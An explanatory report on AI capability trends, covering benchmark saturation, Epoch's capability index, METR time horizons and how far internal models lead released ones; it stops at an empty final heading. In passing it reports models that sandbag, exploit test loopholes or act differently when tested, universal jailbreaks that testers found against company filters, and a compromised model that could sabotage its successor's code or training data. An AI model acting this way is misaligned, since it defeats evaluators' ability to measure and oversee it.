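# Is AI capability still rising, and how far do company-held and government-held systems run ahead of public ones?

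## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs that learn from large numbers of examples to produce text, code, images or actions. Large language models, the type behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached a mass audience in late 2022. Since then, a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has kept releasing stronger ones. People who follow the field often say that AI improves every year, that the companies already hold something better than they sell, and that large effects on jobs and public safety are therefore close.

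That sentence contains three separate claims, and each could be true without the others. If developers improved their models quickly but put each one on sale immediately, they would have no private lead. Progress could also stop tomorrow and employment could still change for a decade, as firms learned to use the AI they had already bought. Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the others, and each claim has its own critics.

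### The three claims and the case against each

The rise in capability is the best documented of these. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that capabilities continued to improve through 2025, especially in mathematics, coding and work without supervision. They think that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically.

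The opposing view, that progress is flattening, predates every model now on sale. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in Fortune (2025) that he had been warning since March 2022 that scaling, the practice of building larger models with more data and computing power, could not keep producing gains forever. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that it was marginally better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. *Tech Trends 2026 update* also reports "early indications" of a plateau this year.

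Test scores do not show a plateau. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many tests, the best score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. Still, it is understandable that many users felt a plateau. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI was finding its improvements mattered little to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions existing models already answered well. The gains of 2025 showed mostly in coding agents, which are programs that write and run software with little help and that most people never use.

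A stronger sceptical case accepts the test scores but questions how well they reflect real-world capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared popular forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He calls the real-world capabilities impressive but far below what the tests imply, and he finds that the gap is growing. Naam accepts that useful capability is rising but disputes how fast.

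The claim that people use systems well behind the best ones combines two gaps with different causes. One is between what a developer has and what it sells. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 while holding back, for months, another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. The other gap is between what is on sale and what most people do with it. *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (Axios, 2026) contrasts power users, who have AI build software and companies, with average users, who use it as a smarter search bar. A subscription and some practice will close much of the gap between these two groups, but they won't give anyone access to a model that its developer has not released.

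Critics think the hidden lead is small or oversold. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) put the head start at weeks for unreleased models and months for early training data on future ones. It also reported that critics see hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development. The mathematics model is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio and colleagues class it among systems specialised for mathematical problems, and a lead in mathematics may not extend to other subjects.

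Researchers are divided on whether the lead will grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures towards release, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, and the answers are predictions.

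The most alarmed statements about near-term effects come from people close to the industry. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The article adds that most people in the same circle think such extreme outcomes are still a few years away.

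An opposing argument is that effects depend more on adoption than on capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates the invention of a method, the products developers build on it, the early users who try those products, and the slower adaptation of everyone else. A language model belongs to the first step and an AI code editor to the second. He sees a big gap between the two and points out that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful.

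This argument is stronger for some effects than for others. Job losses across an economy require thousands of employers to change how they work, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need to persuade anyone else. An accident inside a developer's own systems doesn't require any customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a faulty or compromised model that helps to build its successor could insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the successor's training data.

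### What capability means

A model's capability is what it can do when a competent person sets it up, gives it enough computing power and does not block the request. Nobody observes this directly, so testers estimate it with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so different models' scores are comparable.

A benchmark score can overstate or understate a model's ability. In a February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They also describe "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability. Once the best scores come close to a benchmark's maximum, the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones, a condition known as saturation. Capability also varies between tasks, and the review describes systems that answered expert-level science questions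 but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

Capability differs from reliability, which is how dependably a system does what it can do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it keeps working when conditions change, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm it does when it fails.

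Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of successes when a task is run many times. Two agents can each succeed in half of all attempts and still differ completely on this measure. If one always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, p is either 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. If the other has an even chance on every task, p is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. Their average scores are the same, but an employer could leave the first agent unsupervised on the tasks it can do, whereas someone would have to check everything the second produced. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a higher score will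 work dependably.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs. They can block a capability without removing it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The same model may also behave differently inside the company that made it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that developers may run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than released ones, but describes this as speculation because outsiders have so little information.

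The last distinction is how much computing power a user can apply to a task. Many current models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps use more computing power. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique, called inference-time scaling, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Charnock and colleagues say it can raise a model's effective capability far beyond what the computing power used in training would suggest. A developer with its own data centres may therefore get better results than a paying customer from the same model, and so be ahead of the public without holding any model back.

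### From training to wide use

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. The public frontier is the most capable model that an ordinary customer can use at that time. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the newest models in mid-November 2026, with equal scores on the ECI. Such a list covers only what companies have announced. The stages below describe how a model may move from a laboratory to everyday work.

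| Stage | Who can use the model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The researchers who build it | The model learns from data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips; further training then refines it |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff | They use it for coding, research, producing training data and testing other models |
| Restricted access | Approved organisations | They work with it under conditions, sometimes with fewer safeguards |
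| General release | Any customer | People reach it through an app or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the model itself |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | People download the model's parameters, then run and modify them; the developer cannot take them back |
| Wide use | Much of a profession, an industry or the public | People rely on it in ordinary work |

Few models pass through all six. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a company may use a model internally before releasing it, or may never release it. Anthropic appears to have used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release. AI Frontiers mentions a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and offers only to its engineers. Some models stop at restricted access, at least for a time, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Many commercial models never reach open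 weights, while some developers skip restricted access and publish the weights as soon as a model is ready.

A model can also reach the public in altered form. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to train a large model, keep it to themselves, and sell cheaper models "distilled" from it. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Customers would then get much of the large model's ability without access to the model itself.

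The stages also overlap, because internal use continues after release. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed whenever it does sensitive work inside the company, whether or not outsiders can also buy it. Most other writers reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. The choice of definition affects any count of hidden models, since many "internal" models under the broader definition are also on public sale.

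Two delays follow from this sequence. Release lag is the time from when a capability first exists in a laboratory to when it reaches a given group of users. OpenAI, for example, reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4. Release lag is measured for a capability rather than a particular model, so it ends if a rival releases an equally strong model, even if the original remains unreleased. Adoption lag is the time from when a capability becomes available to when organisations use it widely. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

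Much of the public evidence about a model's early stages comes from its system card, a document in which the developer describes the model, its test results, its risks and its safeguards. Developers usually publish the card at release. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos, and evidence of a leap in hacking ability, before release. No standard procedure requires other developers to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. For now, outsiders who want to measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones depend largely on what each company chooses to say about its own models.

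### Level, rate and acceleration

"Rising" can mean that capability is higher than before, that it is climbing at a steady rate, or that the rate itself is increasing, and people often confuse these meanings. The invented scores below all start at 40 and end at 76.

| Series | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gain each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 76 | 20, 10, 5, 1 |
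| Steady | 40 | 49 | 58 | 67 | 76 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| Accelerating | 40 | 41 | 46 | 56 | 76 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

All three series set a new record every year, so "AI is better than ever" is true of each, including the one that has nearly stopped rising. Someone who sees only the first and last scores cannot tell the series apart. But the expected score for year 5 is about 76 if progress is slowing, 85 if it is steady, and well above 85 if it is accelerating.

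A benchmark's scale can also make progress appear to slow. If it reports the percentage of correct answers, scores must level off near 100% however good the models become. A rise from 98% to 99% looks trivial, although it halves the number of errors.

Other quantities have no ceiling and grow by multiplication. For these, analysts usually quote a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double if its growth rate holds. It equals the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings. A quantity that goes from 30 to 240 in 21 months has doubled three times, so its doubling time is seven months. At that pace it multiplies by about 3.3 in a year; with a doubling time of four months it would multiply by 8. Growth at a constant rate looks like acceleration on an ordinary chart, because each doubling adds more than the one before. It accelerates in the stricter sense only if the doubling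 time shrinks.

Epoch AI's index is a real example of the steady pattern. Its best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps, appeared. The rise has been 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't produce those steps.

The latest evidence conflicts on whether a further acceleration has begun. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that the company's progress on well-specified tests was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important data. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI published richer data of its own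 soon afterwards and, as Mother Jones reported, found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

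## How benchmark scores become a trend

Researchers need comparable scores over several years to tell whether progress is steady or accelerating, and no single benchmark provides them. A new benchmark is usually so hard that both weak and strong models score near zero. It then separates models well, often for only a few months, before scores approach the maximum.

### Two short-lived benchmarks

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs, went through this cycle in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Most of the rise came in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below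 10% early that year. By June, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%.

The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems. The 5% was on the original 50, and the 97.6% was on a corrected set of 43 that Epoch published in June 2026, in an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it gets no credit, so some early scores may have been too low. But the correction can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would mean only about 9% on the sound problems, far below 97.6%.

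ARC-AGI-3 saturated even faster, at least on one test setup. The benchmark puts a model in a game-like environment without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of the environments. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% on another.

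Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains the difference. The standard setup deletes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The other setup let Astra keep its reasoning between moves. The right figure for measuring progress since March is therefore 62.7%. But 99.9% may be the better guide to what Astra can do, because anyone who wanted it to solve these puzzles would let it remember what it had already tried. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that rival developers cannot use the second setup, which makes it useless for ranking companies. ARC Prize also warned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence, since the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

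Developers move on from a benchmark when it no longer makes their products look good or sets them apart. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had saturated both benchmarks. The company's next major launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* in November, instead gave the most prominence to Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and Terminal-Bench-Science. A long trend has to connect tests like these to the ones they replaced.

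### Joining benchmarks into one index

The ECI makes that connection with a statistical model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each AI model one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two: its difficulty D, and a slope α that reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, links the three to the score that the model should get:

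score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score levels off near 0% for much weaker models and near 100% for much stronger ones. If the benchmark has a high slope, the score rises steeply between those levels, so the benchmark saturates quickly.

The table shows invented values for two models and two benchmarks. For model A on the hard benchmark, α(C − D) is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%.

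| | Easy benchmark (D = 0, α = 1) | Hard benchmark (D = 2, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (C = 1) | 73% | 12% |
| Model B (C = 2) | 88% | 50% |

Model B is one unit more capable than model A, so it scores 15 percentage points higher on the easy benchmark and 38 points higher on the hard one. If a later model improved on B by the same amount, it would score only 7 points higher than B on the easy benchmark.

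In practice the researchers start with the scores and infer capability and difficulty from them. Suppose nobody had tested model B on the easy benchmark. Model A's 73% there gives it a capability of 1. Its 12% on the hard benchmark then gives that benchmark a difficulty of 2, provided we already know the slope. Model B scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability must also be 2, and we can place it on the same scale as models tested only on the easy benchmark.

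Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairings. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark scores. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The scores alone do not fix the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and easy benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

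The formula contains no release dates or information about computing power, so when estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, that trend is a finding rather than something built into the method.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. They kept the assumption for simplicity and checked how much accuracy they lost. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained on average about 81% of the variation. Its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A highly specialised model can therefore get a low ECI score and still be excellent at its speciality.

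Epoch AI sets the scale of its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and a rise from 140 to 150 represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 100 to 110. The scale has no maximum. Epoch refits the index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when the model is unchanged.

### The record since GPT-4

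These are some of the models that set a new record on release, with scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
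| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top score on the index barely moved for almost a year after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this the longest run at the top of the index. Scores over the next ten months disproved the plateau that the data suggested in early 2024. A shorter pause came in 2026, when no model in the September table beat Claude Fable 5. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, about two points above the trend line through the earlier reasoning models.

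That line predicts about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174. At 14 points a year, that 10-point range equals more than eight months of progress. The index is good at showing the direction of progress over several years, but progress could slow down or speed up for months before anyone could be confident of the change from these scores.

It is also not much use for deciding which of two close rivals is ahead. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a score of 159 for Opus 5, behind GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, Epoch's refitted data put Opus 5 ahead, at 161.6 to Sol's 161.1. Both gaps are well within the margin of error.

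Other composite indexes can differ from the ECI on larger gaps because they combine different tests. GPT-6 Astra is about 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI. But Latent Space reported that both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis builds from tests of economically useful tasks. The size of any one step therefore depends on which tests an index includes. The long-term rise depends much less on that choice, since 36 points separate GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5.

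### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in data from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set records, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. In the best fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The size and date of the speed-up are uncertain. When Epoch repeated the analysis on resampled data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times and the date of the bend from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines still scored better than one in 80 to 90% of the repeats, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth upward curve.

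April 2024 is also an odd date, because the first reasoning models appeared that September. The date may be early because the two lines were required to meet. If a new kind of model causes a sudden jump, connected lines can't reproduce it, so the closest fit starts climbing before the jump. Epoch's later analysis dropped the requirement. Its line for reasoning models starts in September 2024, nearly 5 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. The later analysis put that older pace at 6 points a year. The earlier one put it at 8, partly because it also included models from 2021 and 2022, when the record was rising steeply.

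The fuller test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which used four measures:

- the ECI;
- METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

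Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five that curved upwards. The most extreme of those five would reach infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can match almost any set of past scores, but if it fits their random variation, it will usually predict new scores badly. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted scores that were not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far each one's predictions were from the results of the following six months. It then added the next model to the data and repeated the process. The test was not completely blind, because Epoch chose its list of curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived.

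On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. The three results also overlap, because FrontierMath problems count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

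WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that developers have not focused their recent training on work under WeirdML's limits, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The second is that only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

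If the data are too thin, we can conclude little from WeirdML. If the working conditions are the cause, the acceleration may be confined to the kinds of task that developers train for. The other three measures can't settle this, because they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Those fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers automatically. We can reasonably conclude that progress on checkable technical work roughly doubled in speed during 2024, but nobody has shown the same for work in general.

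### Objections to the scores

All of these trends depend on the benchmark scores that go into them, and critics have good reasons to distrust some of those scores.

A high benchmark score may partly reflect memory, because the model may have seen the questions before. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published benchmarks and their solutions. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

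Leaks are a serious problem for any single public benchmark, but they explain the whole trend poorly. Scores also rose sharply on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in environments they have never seen. Leaks are also most likely on old benchmarks, where the best models already score near the maximum. The curve is flat there, so those scores have little influence on the newest models' ECI.

In the same audit, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September.

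Faults of this kind normally lower scores, so they are more likely to make progress look smaller than larger. They can also distort the ECI, whose formula assumes that a perfect model scores 100%. If the highest achievable score is lower, the formula will underrate a strong model that has reached it. Faulty tests and leaks are worse together than either is alone, because a model that has memorized the accepted solution will pass where one that solved the problem in its own way may fail. Small gains near the top of SWE-bench Verified are therefore close to worthless as evidence of progress.

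Tuning is harder to rule out. Developers may run benchmarks regularly while they build a model, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes, and can use the results to adjust the model and raise its score. Epoch AI accepts that this can make some models look more capable than they are, and sees signs that makers of open-weight models do it more. It also uses scores reported by developers, who may cherry-pick them. It reduces that bias by running many tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but these steps don't correct for training aimed at the tests. The ECI's breadth helps more, since a developer would have to tune for dozens of benchmarks at once, although benchmarks resemble one another more than they resemble most jobs. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader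 will reward, which may not be what the user wanted.

Test conditions can also skew a comparison. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which another model had replaced it. Safeguards can cause such substitutions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the original Fable 5 was replaced by the older Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those answers, so the score it published combined the two models' results. A restricted model's published score may therefore understate its underlying capability.

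Benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and this is the hardest objection to answer. It is easy to check whether code passes its tests or a numerical answer is right, but much harder to score whether advice was wise or a report answered the question its reader had in mind. The tasks that are easiest to grade are also the easiest to train models on, so benchmarks concentrate on the areas where progress is likely to be fastest.

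Newer benchmarks cover more professional work, and scores on them are also rising. OpenAI reported a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam over the 11 weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests are too recent to show whether progress on this kind of work sped up in 2024. Benchmarks have barely begun to measure other abilities. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model gets better with experience, and found that AI systems struggled to improve.

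## The length of task AI can complete

METR's time horizon, one of the four measures in Epoch AI's test for acceleration, expresses the length of task AI can complete as the time a skilled person needs for the same work. This unit is more familiar than an index score, which shows that one model is better than another but not what the better one can do.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

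### How METR measures it

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.

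The model then attempts every task six to eight times, with tools for running code. METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that links the model's success rate to the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two has the same effect on the exponent as going from one hour to two.

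In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) also gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The curve averages over tasks that differ widely in how hard they are for a model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to the model's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

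### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures are enough to recover its slope. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so:

27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives 1/β = ln(27/289) / ln(1/4) ≈ 1.71 and β ≈ 0.58

With that slope, making a task ten times as long multiplies the odds of failure by only about 3.8. Success therefore changes slowly with task length, so high reliability requires much shorter tasks. At 99%, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and the formula gives 289 × (1/99)^1.71, or about 0.11 minutes. Taken literally, the formula implies that a user who needed 99% reliability could give Opus 4.5 only tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less.

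That estimate of the 99% horizon is unreliable because it extends a curve defined by two numbers far beyond the success rates that determine its shape, and small changes in the inputs have large effects. If the 80% horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would be 67 seconds, ten times as long. A change of that size is realistic, because METR found that other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. The 27-minute figure is also probably too low, since METR calculated it before fixing an error that generally reduced 80% horizons.

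Even the 80% horizon depends partly on how the curve is fitted. METR fits both ends of the curve together, so a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. In a separate note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

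### The record and its doubling times

The table shows 50% horizons in minutes. Most come from METR's January 2026 comparison of its original suite with the current one, which has more long tasks.

| Model | Release | Original suite | Current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
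| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | – | at least 960 |

The estimate for each model is imprecise. On the current task suite, the 95% range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes. But the time horizon has grown more than 270-fold since GPT-4, far more than errors of that size could explain.

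METR estimates how fast the time horizon grows by plotting the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The estimate depends heavily on how early the fitted data begins.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
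| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth was uneven, so the start date of a trend line matters a lot. In the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the horizon rose only from 3.5 to 5 minutes, about half a doubling. It then doubled six times in the 18 months to Opus 4.5. A trend line that starts in 2024 covers almost only this rapid growth. Starting in 2023 includes the flat period as well, and starting in 2019 adds the slower growth before GPT-4.

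The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On the original suite, it was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The newer tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend steeper.

Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The table shows a similar pace, with at least eight doublings in just over three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, or one every four to five months. Seven months describes the whole period since 2019 fairly well but understates the recent pace. The 89-day figure is so short largely because it is measured from a low starting point.

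Part of the climb may also come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, although difficulty does rise steadily outside roughly that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the middle of the supposed acceleration.

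The horizon kept growing quickly after that stretch, however. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, it rose twelvefold in a year, doubling every three to four months. Even METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, about five hours, would mean a doubling roughly every five months. Fithian's result weakens the case for an 89-day doubling time but doesn't justify returning to the seven-month figure.

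The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR overestimated every human time by the same proportion, every horizon would be too long, but the line would have the same slope. ErnestScribbler tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check that.

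### Where the measure runs out

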